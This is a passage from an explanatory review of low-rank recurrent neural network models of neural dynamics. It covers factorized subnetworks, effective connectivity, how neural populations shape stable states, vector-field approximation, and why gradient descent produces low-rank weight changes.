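For many networks, we can choose **A** so that the overlap matrix becomes diagonal, as in the sum-and-difference split above. The components then no longer drive each other directly, although they still share a gain if φ is non-linear. But no choice of **A** does this for the oscillating network with rows (2, −1) and (1, 2), because its eigenvalues are complex and a real diagonal matrix has only real eigenvalues, so the smallest meaningful unit of this network is a pair of components.

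### Looking for groups with independent activity

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, therefore look for groups of components. Their Factored Recurrent Neural Network (FacRNN) writes the connectivity, which they call W, as

W = W₁ + W₂ + … + W_G,

where each W_g is the sum of a few rank-one components. The collective variables of different groups should be statistically independent, meaning that the values in one group carry no information about the values in another. Variables within a group may depend on each other in any way.

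FacRNN treats the low-rank network as a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses data into a few variables and then reconstructs the data from them. The selection vectors compress the neurons' rates into collective variables z, and the output vectors turn these back into activity. Training maximizes

average ELBO − β · KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) … q(z_G) ).

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is high when the reconstruction is accurate and the variables stay close to a standard Gaussian distribution. The second term penalizes dependence between the groups of variables. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far q(z), the joint distribution of all variables pooled over time points, is from the product of the group distributions q(z₁) to q(z_G). The divergence is zero if the groups are independent, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a single group, the penalty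 disappears and the model is an ordinary low-rank network.

Li and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with a known answer. They generated the activity of 20 neurons from two independent systems of three variables each, the Lorenz and Thomas systems. FacRNN, with two groups of three, reduced the dependence between the groups to about 0.13, close to the 0.1 of the true variables. In an ordinary low-rank fit it was about 0.86. All methods reconstructed the activity about equally well, with an R² of roughly 0.85 (1 is a perfect match). Their estimates of the full connectivity matrix were also similar, with correlations of around 0.85 with the true matrix. The methods differed in how they split this matrix, and FacRNN's groups matched the true ones best.

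The ordinary fit may still contain the right groups, even if it doesn't show which variables belong together. Six variables can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, and Li and colleagues tried all ten on the other methods' results. For some methods, the best division recovered the true variables as well as FacRNN did. But they chose the best division by comparing the results with the true variables, which are unknown for a brain. The number of possible divisions also grows quickly, since twelve variables can be divided into six pairs in 10,395 ways.

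FacRNN needs the number and size of the groups in advance. When Li and colleagues allowed four variables per group instead of three, the R² between recovered and true variables was 0.84, and with three groups of four it was 0.78. Both values were lower than with the correct setting but higher than for the methods without groups.

Li and colleagues' first biological data set contains recordings of 154 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex while the animal reached in eight directions. With two collective variables, the ordinary fit matched the horizontal and vertical hand positions with an R² of about 0.5, and FacRNN with two single-variable groups reached 0.65. Two groups of two variables reached about 0.8, and four single-variable groups did worse. They suggest that one subnetwork may control horizontal movement and another vertical movement.

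Because the reach directions are symmetric, they also compared the groups with rotated axes. The match was best for the horizontal and vertical axes and fell sharply near 45 degrees, while the ordinary fits showed no consistent preference. Rotating the eight directions by 45 degrees gives the same set, so their layout cannot explain the preference for horizontal and vertical axes. That preference could still come from arm mechanics or habit, both of which Li and colleagues mention, rather than from two separate circuits.

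The second data set is a trial-averaged voltage recording of the upper surface of one mouse's cortex while pulses of air hit its left whiskers 30 times per second. An ordinary fit with twelve variables spread the oscillations caused by the air pulses over many components, while FacRNN with six groups of two variables concentrated them in one group. Average dependence was 0.110 between groups and 0.201 within them. Changing the number of groups while keeping twelve variables did not affect reconstruction quality, so this measure could not show which grouping was right.

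### Does independence reveal separate mechanisms?

Two components can be connected even if their activity is independent at each moment. Consider a linear network with overlap rows (0.5, −1) and (1, 0.5), in which equally strong, independent noise drives κ₁ and κ₂. Each variable strongly influences the other, but over time their values form a round Gaussian cloud. The value of κ₁ therefore doesn't help to predict κ₂ at the same moment, although it does help to predict κ₂ a little later. FacRNN's penalty would be zero for this pair because it does not depend on the order of the time points.

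Every rotation of a round Gaussian cloud also gives two independent variables, so independence can't identify a unique split of this network. Li and colleagues note that independence is informative mainly when the underlying sources are not Gaussian.

Conversely, unconnected components can have dependent activity if they receive the same input. This matters for the mouse recordings because Li and colleagues fitted their models to brain data without external inputs. If the air pulses drive two brain regions at the same time, the model could place both regions in one group and account for their shared response with a connection between them.

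Li and colleagues also tested a more direct approach, which constrains the weights by penalizing overlaps between components of different groups. These overlaps are the terms through which one group drives another. In theory, however, the penalty is valid only for linear networks, because groups with zero overlap can still influence each other through a shared gain. Stronger evidence for separate mechanisms would come from stimulating one group and checking whether the others respond. Without such a test, the subnetworks that FacRNN finds are hypotheses about the circuit, and Li and colleagues present those from the motor cortex as hypotheses too.

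### Different matrices with the same dynamics

All the splits so far leave the connectivity matrix unchanged. But different matrices can also produce the same activity, so we may not know which matrix to split.

The reason lies in the selection vectors. A selection vector affects the network only through its overlap with the firing rates, nᵀφ(x)/N. If φ is linear and the network starts at rest, the activity always remains in the space spanned by the output and input vectors. Any part of n perpendicular to this space then has no effect. Valente and colleagues remove this part from every selection vector and call the resulting matrix the effective connectivity. (Beiran and colleagues use the same term for the gain-weighted overlaps, or effective couplings.)

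To test whether activity reveals this matrix, Valente and colleagues trained low-rank networks of 512 neurons on four tasks. They then trained new networks of the same size and rank to reproduce the activity of the first ones, and correlated the connection strengths of the two:

| Task | Correlation of raw weights | Correlation of effective connectivity | Match of activity (R²) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
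| Decision making | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 2 |
| Context-dependent decision making | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Delayed match-to-sample | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 2 |

This comparison uses whole matrices, so it doesn't depend on how anyone splits them. In the first three tasks, the fits recovered the effective connectivity almost completely, even though the raw weights agreed only moderately. Training helps explain the difference, because plain gradient descent changes a selection vector only by adding multiples of the firing-rate patterns that occur during the task. In directions orthogonal to all of these patterns, the vector keeps its random initial values, which differ between networks.

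The delayed match-to-sample task, in which the network compares two stimuli separated by a pause, is an exception. Its activity matches best but its effective connectivity has the lowest correlation, so an accurate fit does not guarantee correct weights. A condition that Kim and colleagues later derived may explain this. Even with the collective variables fixed, activity reveals the distribution of output and input loadings only if it explores every dimension of the space that these vectors span.

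### When is it safe to discard part of a selection vector?

Valente and colleagues justify their definition by saying that selection vectors affect the dynamics only through their projections onto the output and input vectors. This is exactly true for linear networks. But with a non-linear φ, the firing rates generally lie outside the space that contains the input currents, because φ acts on each neuron separately.

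For example, the first component of the four-neuron network has m = (2, 1, −1, 2) and selection vector n = (1, 2, 0, −1). The part of n along m is (0.4, 0.2, −0.2, 0.4). In a linear network, n and this shorter vector both give a feedback of 0.5 at κ = 1. With the hyperbolic tangent, the firing rates at κ = 1 are (0.96, 0.76, −0.76, 0.96). The feedback is then 0.38 with n but only 0.27 with the shorter vector, so the part of n perpendicular to m contributes almost 30 percent of the total.

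Kim and colleagues' general rule is that the dynamics of very large networks depend on the selection vectors only through their average loading among neurons with the same output loadings, input loadings and bias. If all loadings come from one Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and the neurons have no separate biases, this average is a weighted sum of the output and input loadings. This is exactly the part of the selection vectors that Valente and colleagues keep, so they are justified in discarding the rest.

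With several populations, replacing n by its projection onto m may change the network's stable states. Beiran and colleagues describe a rank-one network with two Gaussian populations and an overlap between m and n below 1. It has three stable states, one at zero activity and two at higher activity. After this replacement, feedback would start below 1 and weaken as activity grew, so only the state at zero would remain. Projecting n separately within each population would preserve all three states, but this requires knowing which population each neuron belongs to.

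Finite networks add a smaller error. If the discarded loadings are independent of all others, the typical size of their overlap with the firing rates shrinks as 1/√N. For 512 neurons, this is at most about 4 percent of the value that perfect alignment would give. An error of this size hardly matters for a network with two well-separated stable states, but it can make the activity of a ring attractor drift. Valente and colleagues' test measures neither error, because it compares two effective connectivity matrices without checking whether these matrices alone reproduce the activity.

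In Kim and colleagues' framework, the researcher has to choose the undetermined part. They estimate the average of the selection loadings from the activity and model the variation around it as Gaussian, the least structured distribution with a given mean and covariance. The activity does not determine this covariance, so they set it by hand. They suggest that perturbation experiments or biological constraints, such as Dale's law, could help determine it.

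A perturbation can help because it changes which parts of the selection vector n affect the network's activity. Stimulating a chosen set of neurons adds a new input vector, and any component whose selection vector overlaps with it will respond, even if the overlapping part had no effect before. *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics* (Zhang, 2025) tested a similar idea on dense networks. A network of 200 neurons learned a delayed decision task, and several "twins" of the same size learned to match its activity neuron by neuron. The twins reproduced the activity almost perfectly, but their connections differed considerably from the original's.

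When the original and its twins received identical stimulation, their activity diverged drastically. But Zhang fitted small circuit models to the networks' responses and found the same low-rank connectivity in all of them. Stimulation aligned with this shared structure had very consistent effects. These results come from a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes. They suggest that researchers can predict the effects of some perturbations from activity alone, if they perturb the network along directions that the activity constrains.

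### Differences that appear only during learning

Even such perturbations do not reveal some differences between networks. Ger and Barak study these differences in the linear rank-one network whose output depends on only four overlaps. Two are the overlaps of the input and output vectors with the selection vector, and two are their overlaps with the readout vector, whose weights produce the network's output. Ger and Barak call all four loss-visible because they determine the loss, or error, that training reduces.

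Six other quantities are loss-invisible: the overlap between the input and output vectors, the overlap between the selection and readout vectors, and the squared lengths of all four vectors. They do not affect what the network currently does, but they determine how training changes it. This happens because gradient descent adjusts the vectors, not the overlaps themselves. If I is the input vector, w is the readout vector and ⟨ab⟩ is the overlap of two vectors a and b, the overlap of m and n changes during training at the rate

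−(1/N) [ (⟨mm⟩ + ⟨nn⟩) g_mn + ⟨mI⟩ g_nI + ⟨nw⟩ g_wm ].

Each g is the slope of the error with respect to the overlap in its index. The slopes depend only on visible overlaps, but the factors that multiply them are all invisible. The ten quantities form a closed system, so two networks with the same ten values will learn in the same way, even if their individual weights differ.

The equation also shows that rescaling the two vectors of a component can affect learning. If we double m and halve n, the connectivity matrix stays the same. The network's output does too, because the opposite changes in two of the visible overlaps cancel. But if both vectors originally had a mean squared loading of 1, the sum ⟨mm⟩ + ⟨nn⟩ rises from 2 to 4.25. With the other two terms at zero, training then changes the overlap of m and n more than twice as fast. This applies to training that adjusts m and n separately.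 If training adjusts the entries of J directly, the way we write J as a product makes no difference.

Discarding part of n can also change how a network learns. In a linear network, the part of n perpendicular to the output and input vectors has no effect on activity, but it contributes to ⟨nn⟩ and may overlap with the readout vector. Two networks with the same effective connectivity can therefore respond differently to the same training.

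To demonstrate this kind of hidden difference, Ger and Barak constructed two linear networks with identical visible overlaps but different invisible ones. The networks had the same activity and outputs, and adding noise to the input did not distinguish them. Ger and Barak then trained both to output a smoothed version of a random input. The outputs soon diverged, and only one network's error plateaued before falling. The ten-variable equations predicted both learning curves. Ger and Barak propose using learning this way to test a circuit's structure, and they call the method perturbation-by-learning.

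Which quantities are invisible depends on φ. In a large non-linear network with Gaussian loadings, the lengths of the input and output vectors and the overlap between them become visible, because they determine how widely the neurons' input currents vary and therefore the average gain. The lengths of the selection and readout vectors and the overlap between them remain invisible.

Ger and Barak also asked whether invisible overlaps could store a record of past training. In the linear network, the invisible overlaps stored no such record under ordinary gradient descent with very small steps. After training on one task, then another, then the first again, all ten quantities returned to their earlier values. To test non-linear networks, Ger and Barak created ten pairs of initially identical networks, trained one member of each pair on a memory task and the other on an integration task, and then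 trained both on a common third task. After they added a little noise to the overlaps, a classifier could still tell from the invisible ones which task a network had learned first, but its accuracy with the visible ones fell to chance.

They simulated this last experiment with the ten-variable equations rather than with full networks, which guaranteed that the loadings stayed Gaussian. In full networks, they found that the Gaussian assumption held for small learning steps but failed with larger ones or with Adam, a widely used training algorithm. The number of overlaps grows with the square of the rank, so a network with several components could have many more hidden differences of this kind.

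## Why does it matter how the weights are distributed across neurons?

An overlap is an average over all neurons, so it doesn't show which neurons produce it. Suppose every neuron takes part in every component in one network, while each component has its own group of neurons in another. The two networks can have the same overlaps but different numbers of stable states.

Beiran and colleagues describe these differences with a Gaussian mixture. Each neuron belongs to one of P populations, and population p contains a fraction αₚ of all neurons. A neuron's loadings come from its population's own Gaussian distribution, which forms a cloud in loading space. The means set the cloud's center, and the variances and covariances set its shape. Two clouds may share a center and differ only in shape, so populations don't have to look like separate clusters.

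The rank and the number of populations are separate choices. The rank sets the number of collective variables. Adding populations leaves that number unchanged but changes the equations the variables follow.

### Fraction, covariance and gain

The recurrent drive to κᵣ is the average of n⁽ʳ⁾φ(x) over all neurons. In a very large network, we can compute this average for each population separately and weight the results by αₚ. Suppose that all loadings have mean zero and that there is no external input. The input current x then has a Gaussian distribution within each population, so we can apply Stein's lemma to each of them, as we did earlier to a single population. This gives

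τ dκᵣ/dt = −κᵣ + Σₛ Eᵣₛ κₛ, with Eᵣₛ = Σₚ αₚ Cᵣₛ⁽ᵖ⁾ Gₚ.

Eᵣₛ is the effective coupling from component s to component r. Each population contributes the product of three numbers:

- The fraction αₚ is the population's share of the neurons. Halving a population and doubling its covariances leaves the equation unchanged, although a smaller group follows it less precisely.
- The covariance Cᵣₛ⁽ᵖ⁾ measures whether the neurons that component s drives most strongly also have large loadings on the selection vector of component r. It is negative if they tend to have loadings of the opposite sign.
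- The gain Gₚ is the average slope of φ in the population. It falls as the input currents spread out, and their variance is the sum of κₛ² times the population's variance of m⁽ˢ⁾.

The weights fix the fraction of neurons in each population and the covariance of their loadings, so only each population's gain changes with the network's state. A population with small loadings on an active output vector keeps a high gain while other populations saturate.

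If a population's selection loadings have a non-zero mean, the population also contributes the product of that mean, its average firing rate and the fraction of neurons it contains. Beiran and colleagues call the sum of these contributions the effective input. The variance of the selection loadings does not appear in the equations, but it must be large enough to allow the required covariances.

### What a single population cannot do

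With one population, the same gain scales all effective couplings, so activity cannot strengthen one coupling relative to another. This is why a single population of any rank has at most two stable fixed points, as Beiran and colleagues found.

This result assumes infinitely many neurons, a hyperbolic tangent, no external input, loadings with mean zero, and distinct real eigenvalues. Without the condition on the eigenvalues, the network can have the ring or the oscillation from the earlier examples, or a sphere of fixed points at higher rank. The result also assumes that the output loadings are uncorrelated and have variance one, but this doesn't restrict it, because we can always split the connectivity so that they are uncorrelated and have that variance.

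The assumption about the mean matters more. A rank-one network with a single Gaussian population has three stable states when m has mean 1 and variance 0.01, n has mean 5.5, and their covariance is −5. Near κ = 0, the feedback is 5.5 − 5 = 0.5, so weak activity dies out. At κ = 5.5, almost all neurons fire at a rate close to 1 and their gain is close to zero, so the covariance term vanishes and the mean term supplies the 5.5 needed to sustain the activity. The third stable state is the mirror image at κ = −5.5.

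Training can also violate the Gaussian assumption, as Ger and Barak found with larger learning steps. The limit of two states then no longer applies, although the network doesn't necessarily have more than two.

### Two populations and four stable states

To see how populations lift the limit, take a rank-two network and put each component in a different half of the neurons. In the first half, m⁽¹⁾ has variance one and a covariance of 4 with n⁽¹⁾, while all loadings on the second component are zero. The other half is the same with the components exchanged. The effective couplings are

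E₁₁ = ½ × 4 × G(κ₁) and E₂₂ = ½ × 4 × G(κ₂),

and the couplings between the components are zero. Each variable now has its own gain. Feedback balances decay at a gain of 0.5, which again happens at κ = ±1.34. As κ₁ and κ₂ settle independently, the network has four stable states: (1.34, 1.34), (1.34, −1.34), (−1.34, 1.34) and (−1.34, −1.34).

The network also has fixed points where only one component is active, such as (1.34, 0), but they are unstable. At these points, the neurons of the second component are silent and have a gain of 1, so a small κ₂ grows at the rate −1 + 2 = 1, in units of 1/τ. In a single population, activity in the first component would halve this gain.

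The overlap matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), like that of the ring attractor in the earlier examples. Each output vector has variance ½ across all neurons, and a single Gaussian population with the same means, variances and covariances as the pooled loadings would have a ring of fixed points with radius 1.9. We therefore cannot use statistics that describe only pairs of loadings across the whole network to distinguish a network that stores an angle from one that stores two binary choices. The two networks differ in which neurons have the large loadings.

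No connections run between the two halves, so they evolve independently. Deleting the first component leaves κ₂ at ±1.34, and rescaling the first component changes only κ₁. The four states also persist when the components are unequal. If we lower the second covariance from 4 to 3, the second component's overlap falls to 1.5 and κ₂ moves to ±0.84, while κ₁ stays at ±1.34. In a single population with the same overlaps, only the two states of the stronger component would be stable.

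The components don't have to be completely separated either. Suppose each one also has loadings in the other half of the neurons, with a smaller variance and a proportionally smaller covariance, and the overlaps stay at 2. At any state where κ₁ and κ₂ are equally large, raising κ₁ and lowering κ₂ reduces the gain mainly where component 1 has its larger loadings, which pushes the state back. The four states remain stable until the two halves become statistically identical, and then the states merge into the ring.

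The construction extends to any rank. With R equal groups of neurons, one for each component, a covariance of 2R within each group gives every component a self-feedback of 2 at weak activity. The network then has 2ᴿ stable states, or 1,024 for ten components.

### Several states along one output vector

Populations can also add states without adding components. In the rank-one network with three stable states that Beiran and colleagues describe, m and n have a covariance of −10 in one half of the neurons and 4.5 in the other. The variance of m is 1.98 in the first half and only 0.02 in the second, so the first half saturates much sooner. The effective feedback is

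E = ½ × (−10) × G₁ + ½ × 4.5 × G₂,

which gives the following values:

| κ | Gain of the negative half | Gain of the positive half | Effective feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2.75 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.98 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| 6.45 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Near zero, the negative half suppresses all activity. By κ = 4, the negative half has almost saturated, and the positive half amplifies activity until κ reaches about 6.45, where the feedback is 1. The network can therefore remain silent or hold activity of either sign. Adding populations that saturate at other levels can create more stable states along the same line.

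Symmetry can also create stable states. Beiran and colleagues arranged the mean loadings of six populations at the corners of a regular hexagon, both in the plane of m⁽¹⁾ and m⁽²⁾ and in the plane of n⁽¹⁾ and n⁽²⁾. Covariances between output and selection loadings were zero, so the overlap between them came only from the means. Rotating the hexagon by 60 degrees doesn't change the distribution of loadings, so if there is a stable state in one direction, there are five more. These states exist only if the product of the two hexagons' radii exceeds 2.

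Hopfield networks are a limiting case of this design. If a network stores R patterns of +1s and −1s, each neuron has one of 2ᴿ possible combinations of signs. Neurons with the same combination have identical loadings and form one population. With three patterns, the eight populations are at the corners of a cube. Beiran and colleagues find six stable states, one for each pattern and one for its negative. Eight more become stable when the mean loadings are large. These correspond to the known false memories of Hopfield networks, which mix all three patterns.

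A Hopfield network with two patterns is a version of the four-state example. The two patterns agree in about half of the neurons and are opposite in the rest, so their sum is zero wherever they are opposite and their difference is zero wherever they agree. We can use the earlier identity for two components to split the connectivity into one component for the sum and one for the difference. Each component then connects neurons within only one of the two groups, and there are no connections between the groups. The network is therefore equivalent to two independent switches, whose four combined states are the two patterns and their negatives.

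### Approximating any vector field

A vector field F assigns a velocity to each state κ, and so defines a dynamical system τ dκ/dt = F(κ). Beiran and colleagues show that a rank-R network with enough populations and a constant external input can approximate any such R-dimensional system on a bounded region, as long as F is bounded and piecewise continuous and φ is not a polynomial.

The proof rests on a comparison with an ordinary feedforward network. A low-rank network follows F exactly if

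F(κ) + κ = (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ φ(mᵢ · κ + Iᵢ),

where mᵢ and nᵢ contain neuron i's loadings on the R output and selection vectors, and Iᵢ is its constant input. The right-hand side is also the formula for a feedforward network with one hidden layer. It receives the R values of κ, passes them through N hidden units, and returns R numbers. The output loadings are the weights into each hidden unit, the constant input is its bias, and the selection loadings divided by N are its outgoing weights. According to the universal approximation theorem, a standard result about such networks, a sum of this form can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like if it has enough hidden units. (If F has jumps, a sum of smooth curves cannot match it closely at every point near a jump.)

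We can replace each hidden unit with a population of neurons that have identical loadings. If the loadings vary within the population, averaging over them turns φ into a different non-linear curve, but Beiran and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies.

The constant input is necessary because the hyperbolic tangent is symmetric about the origin. Without input, reversing the sign of κ reverses the sign of the velocity, so every stable state has a mirror image. For example, the network could not have κ = 1 as its only stable state. A separate input to each neuron removes this restriction.

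Rank still limits the dynamics, however many populations the network has. A rank-one network under constant input cannot oscillate, because its state moves along a line and would have to pass the same point in both directions. Similarly, a rank-two network cannot be chaotic, because trajectories of a smooth system in a plane cannot cross.

The approximation may fail outside the chosen region. The hyperbolic tangent limits the recurrent drive, so decay dominates when κ is large. Beiran and colleagues prove that the network can match a target everywhere only if decay also dominates the target's dynamics at large values.

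The theorem does not specify how many populations or neurons a given system needs, or how to find their loadings. It also doesn't imply that a network could learn these loadings through training, or that only one set would work. Even a very accurate approximation of the vector field may behave differently from the original system in the long run. A ring attractor can break up into a few fixed points after an arbitrarily small change, and in a chaotic system small errors grow until the approximate trajectory no longer follows the original one.

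If a network needs a separate population for almost every neuron, the word "population" loses much of its meaning. Beiran and colleagues acknowledge that discrete populations may be the wrong interpretation when an approximation requires many of them.

### Building a network for a chosen vector field

Beiran and colleagues also provide an algorithm for finding suitable populations. It first fixes their number and sizes, then randomly chooses the means and variances of the output and input loadings. These choices determine each population's average firing rate and gain at any value of κ. The remaining unknowns are the means of the selection loadings and their covariances with the output loadings. The equation for dκ/dt is linear in these unknowns, so linear regression can find the values that best reproduce the target velocities at a chosen set of points.

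One test of the algorithm used the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-dimensional system with a non-sinusoidal rhythm. A rank-two network has six unknowns per population (two means and four covariances), so a network with 15 populations has 90. A grid of 30 by 30 points provides 1,800 equations to fit them.

Plain regression produced enormous parameter values because many of the populations' contributions were nearly interchangeable. Such values are harmless in the equations for infinitely many neurons, but they caused very large errors when Beiran and colleagues drew loadings for 2,000 neurons per population. Ridge regression, which penalizes large parameters, solved the problem with only a small loss of accuracy. With 15 populations, the network oscillated much like the target but with a somewhat different shape and frequency. With 35, the equations matched the target much better, but simulations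 with 2,000 neurons per population did not necessarily improve, because each added population contributed its own sampling errors.

These networks are large, with 30,000 neurons for 15 populations, because the algorithm determines only the statistics of the loadings. Methods that choose every loading individually can use far fewer. But the large networks barely depend on any individual neuron, so deleting some does little harm.

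Arora and Pillow (2025) take this second approach, building on the Neural Engineering Framework, in *Efficient Training of Minimal and Maximal Low-Rank Recurrent Neural Networks*. They treat each neuron as a random curved function of κ and fit the target vector field as a weighted sum of these functions. To find a small network, they use a variant of orthogonal matching pursuit. The basic form repeatedly adds the function that best matches the remaining error, then refits the weights of all the chosen functions. Because it chooses one function at a time, this kind of procedure can miss a smaller combination that works equally well.

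At the other extreme, Arora and Pillow let the number of neurons go to infinity. The network then becomes a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that here describes which vector fields are plausible before any fitting. They can then calculate how well different settings of the neurons' activation functions explain the target, and the best settings also improved finite networks. They report that their online training method was more accurate than FORCE, the feedback-training method of Sussillo and Abbott, while using smaller networks. It also outperformed backpropagation, the standard gradient-based method, on networks of similar size and took much less time.

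Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, extend the construction to systems with random noise. They minimize

‖F(κ) + κ − Sφ(Mκ + b) − c‖ + λ‖σ²**I** − BBᵀ‖.

The first term is the error in the vector field. The columns of M are the output vectors, the rows of S are the selection vectors with the factor 1/N included, and b and c are constant offsets. The second term measures how far the noise in the collective variables, with covariance BBᵀ, is from the target noise, which is equally strong and independent in every direction (**I** is the identity matrix). The number λ sets the relative weight of the two errors.

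They optimized all these quantities with backpropagation. A network of 64 neurons reproduced a noisy Van der Pol oscillator, and the networks for two chaotic three-variable systems, Lorenz and Dadras, had 512 and 1,024 neurons. A network of 256 neurons had four stable states in a plane, much like the four-state example. A constant input could favor one state, and changing the input midway moved the network to another. Networks of 128 neurons moved through three, four or five states in a fixed order without any change in input.

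For the Van der Pol system, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues compared backpropagation with ridge regression in networks of 64 to 4,096 neurons, repeating the fit 50 times at each size. Backpropagation was considerably more accurate, but it could adjust the output vectors and offsets, whereas the ridge regression left them at random values. This difference may explain the apparent contradiction with Arora and Pillow's result. The training targets may also differ. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues fitted the vector field directly, and they cite earlier work in which a form of regression outperformed backpropagation through time, which trains a network on whole sequences. The evidence suggests that a good choice of output loadings can greatly reduce the number of neurons needed, but it doesn't favor one algorithm in general.

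Adding noise requires the strong assumption that it pushes the activity only along the output vectors. Noise in other directions would change the firing rates without changing κ, so the collective variables would no longer determine their own future. Independent noise in every neuron would violate this assumption. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues instead use correlated noise learned during training, and they acknowledge that it's unclear how a biological circuit could acquire the right correlations.

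## Why do trained dense networks contain low-rank structure?

The networks in the previous sections have low rank because someone built that limit into them. Researchers more often train dense networks, in which gradient descent can change every one of the N² weights. They often describe the results as low-rank too, which can mean three different things:

- The trained connectivity matrix J has low rank.
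- The change that training made has low rank. This change is ΔJ = J − J₀, where J₀ is the matrix before training.
- The activity is low-dimensional, which means that a few patterns across neurons account for most of its variation.

These properties can occur separately. Training usually starts from a random weight matrix, which has rank N, and adding a rank-two change leaves the rank at N − 2 or more. The activity of such a network can still be low-dimensional, for example if it settles into one of two states on every trial. Conversely, independent noise in every neuron spreads the activity over N dimensions even if J has rank one. The best evidence from dense networks concerns the change in weights during training, not the trained matrix.

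### Measuring the change

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, trained dense networks of 256 neurons on three tasks. They drew the initial weights independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance g²/N, so g sets the strength of the random connections. After training, they truncated ΔJ at different ranks, left J₀ intact, and measured the error. Without initial connections (g = 0), it fell to about zero at these ranks:

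| Task | What the network has to do | Inputs | Outputs | Rank needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | remember the sign of the last pulse in each of two channels | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Context-dependent decision | report the sign of one of two noisy signals, chosen by a context cue | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Delayed discrimination | report which of two successive pulses was larger | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The task with the fewest channels needed the highest rank, so the number of inputs and outputs alone does not determine the required rank. Networks with random initial connections were judged by a slightly looser criterion, the rank at which the error fell below 5 percent of its value before training. This rank was between 2 and 10 in all three tasks. It increased with g in the flip-flop task but changed less in the other two.

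The trained matrix itself did not have low rank. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the random initial matrix J₀, it is about g√N, or 14.4 for 256 neurons and g = 0.9. The norm of ΔJ did not grow with N and shrank as g increased, so in a large trained network J₀ has a much larger norm than ΔJ. The network still depends on both parts. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of J₀ and kept ΔJ, performance dropped sharply unless the initial connections were very weak.

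They found the same pattern in a two-layer LSTM with 256 units per layer, trained to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. The network kept its final accuracy when they added only ten components of each matrix's change during training to its initial weights. When they truncated the full matrices instead, they needed more than half of all components to come close to that accuracy.

Later papers do not always maintain this distinction. *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, for example, cites these results in one place as evidence that trained networks typically have low rank and elsewhere, correctly, as evidence about weight updates.

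### Why gradient descent produces few components

To explain the low rank, Schuessler and colleagues analyzed a linear network with one constant input and one output, which has to reach a target value z* by the end of a long trial. Gradient descent changes only the recurrent weights. If b is the input vector, w is the readout vector and **I** is the identity matrix, the activity settles at x = (**I** − J)⁻¹b and the output is z = wᵀx. (Both b and w have length one here, so no factor 1/N is needed.) Training then changes the weights at the rate

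dJ/dt = (z* − z) p xᵀ, with p = (**I** − Jᵀ)⁻¹w,

where t is training time. Every update is a single outer product. Its selection vector x is the network's current activity, and its output vector p states how much a small extra input to each neuron would change the output. The task supplies only one activity pattern and one error, so each update has rank one, although it may change all N² weights.

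Many rank-one updates can add up to a high-rank matrix only if p and x keep turning in new directions. In a network that starts without recurrent connections, p = w and x = b at first, so the first updates are multiples of w bᵀ. This component passes the input to the readout. In a large network, the random vectors w and b are almost perpendicular, so the component initially provides almost no feedback. As it grows, x gains a part along w and p gains a part along b. Both vectors remain combinations of w and b, so the total change has rank at most two.

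In practice, the rank of ΔJ is close to one. Its first singular value grows in proportion to training time. The second grows with the cube of training time, which is slower at first, and training ends before it becomes large. Solving the equations for a very large network gives final singular values of about 0.43 and 0.006 for a target of 0.5, and about 0.85 and 0.05 for a target of 2.

With random initial connections, training can combine b and w with J₀ in many ways, so the limit of two no longer applies. But the first component still reduces the error before others have grown much, and the change remains approximately rank one. Schuessler and colleagues suggest that harder tasks work similarly, with components emerging one after another until the error is gone. They derived this only for linear networks and note that a non-linear φ may generate further directions. The theory therefore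 makes the low rank observed in their three non-linear tasks plausible but doesn't prove it.

### Why random initial weights speed up learning

In the three non-linear tasks, training needed fewer passes as g increased, until very strong random connections made the activity chaotic. The linear network shows where the advantage comes from. Before training, its activity is

x = b + J₀b + J₀²b + …,

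because the random connections pass the input on again and again. In a large network with g below 1, these terms are almost perpendicular, and their squared lengths are 1, g², g⁴ and so on. The squared length of x is therefore β = 1/(1 − g²), and the same is true of p.

Longer vectors speed up training in two ways. The first updates are β times as large, because their size is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A change of a given size also has β times as much effect on the output, because the random connections amplify the signal on its way into the new component and again on its way out. To a first approximation, training is therefore β² times faster, which is about 2.4 times for g = 0.6 and 28 times for g = 0.9. Simulations of linear networks with 1,024 neurons followed this scaling well.

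The amplification works only with the random matrix J₀ that was present during training, because p and x both contain it. If we shuffle J₀ afterwards, the theory predicts that the output falls from z* to (1 − g²)² z*, or 41 percent of the target for g = 0.6. This explains why shuffling also damaged the networks trained on the non-linear tasks.

Random initial connections can also make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable. In one test, Schuessler and colleagues used the same vector for input and readout and trained a linear network to oscillate. Without initial connections, training failed because an oscillation needs at least two directions and only one was available. Training succeeded with connection strengths of g = 0.4 and g = 0.8. However, stronger connections can also make learning fail. This happened in the network from the main analysis when the target was 4 and g was 0.8, because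 an eigenvalue crossed 1 during training and the gradient exploded.

### Do the components stay the same throughout training?

A change that has low rank at the end of training could have passed through many different components on the way. In 2023, Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick examined the whole course of training in *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*. They stacked the connectivity matrices from successive trials into a three-way array and asked how well a few fixed components could describe it:

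J⁽ᵏ⁾ = c₁⁽ᵏ⁾ m⁽¹⁾n⁽¹⁾ᵀ + … + c_R⁽ᵏ⁾ m⁽ᴿ⁾n⁽ᴿ⁾ᵀ,

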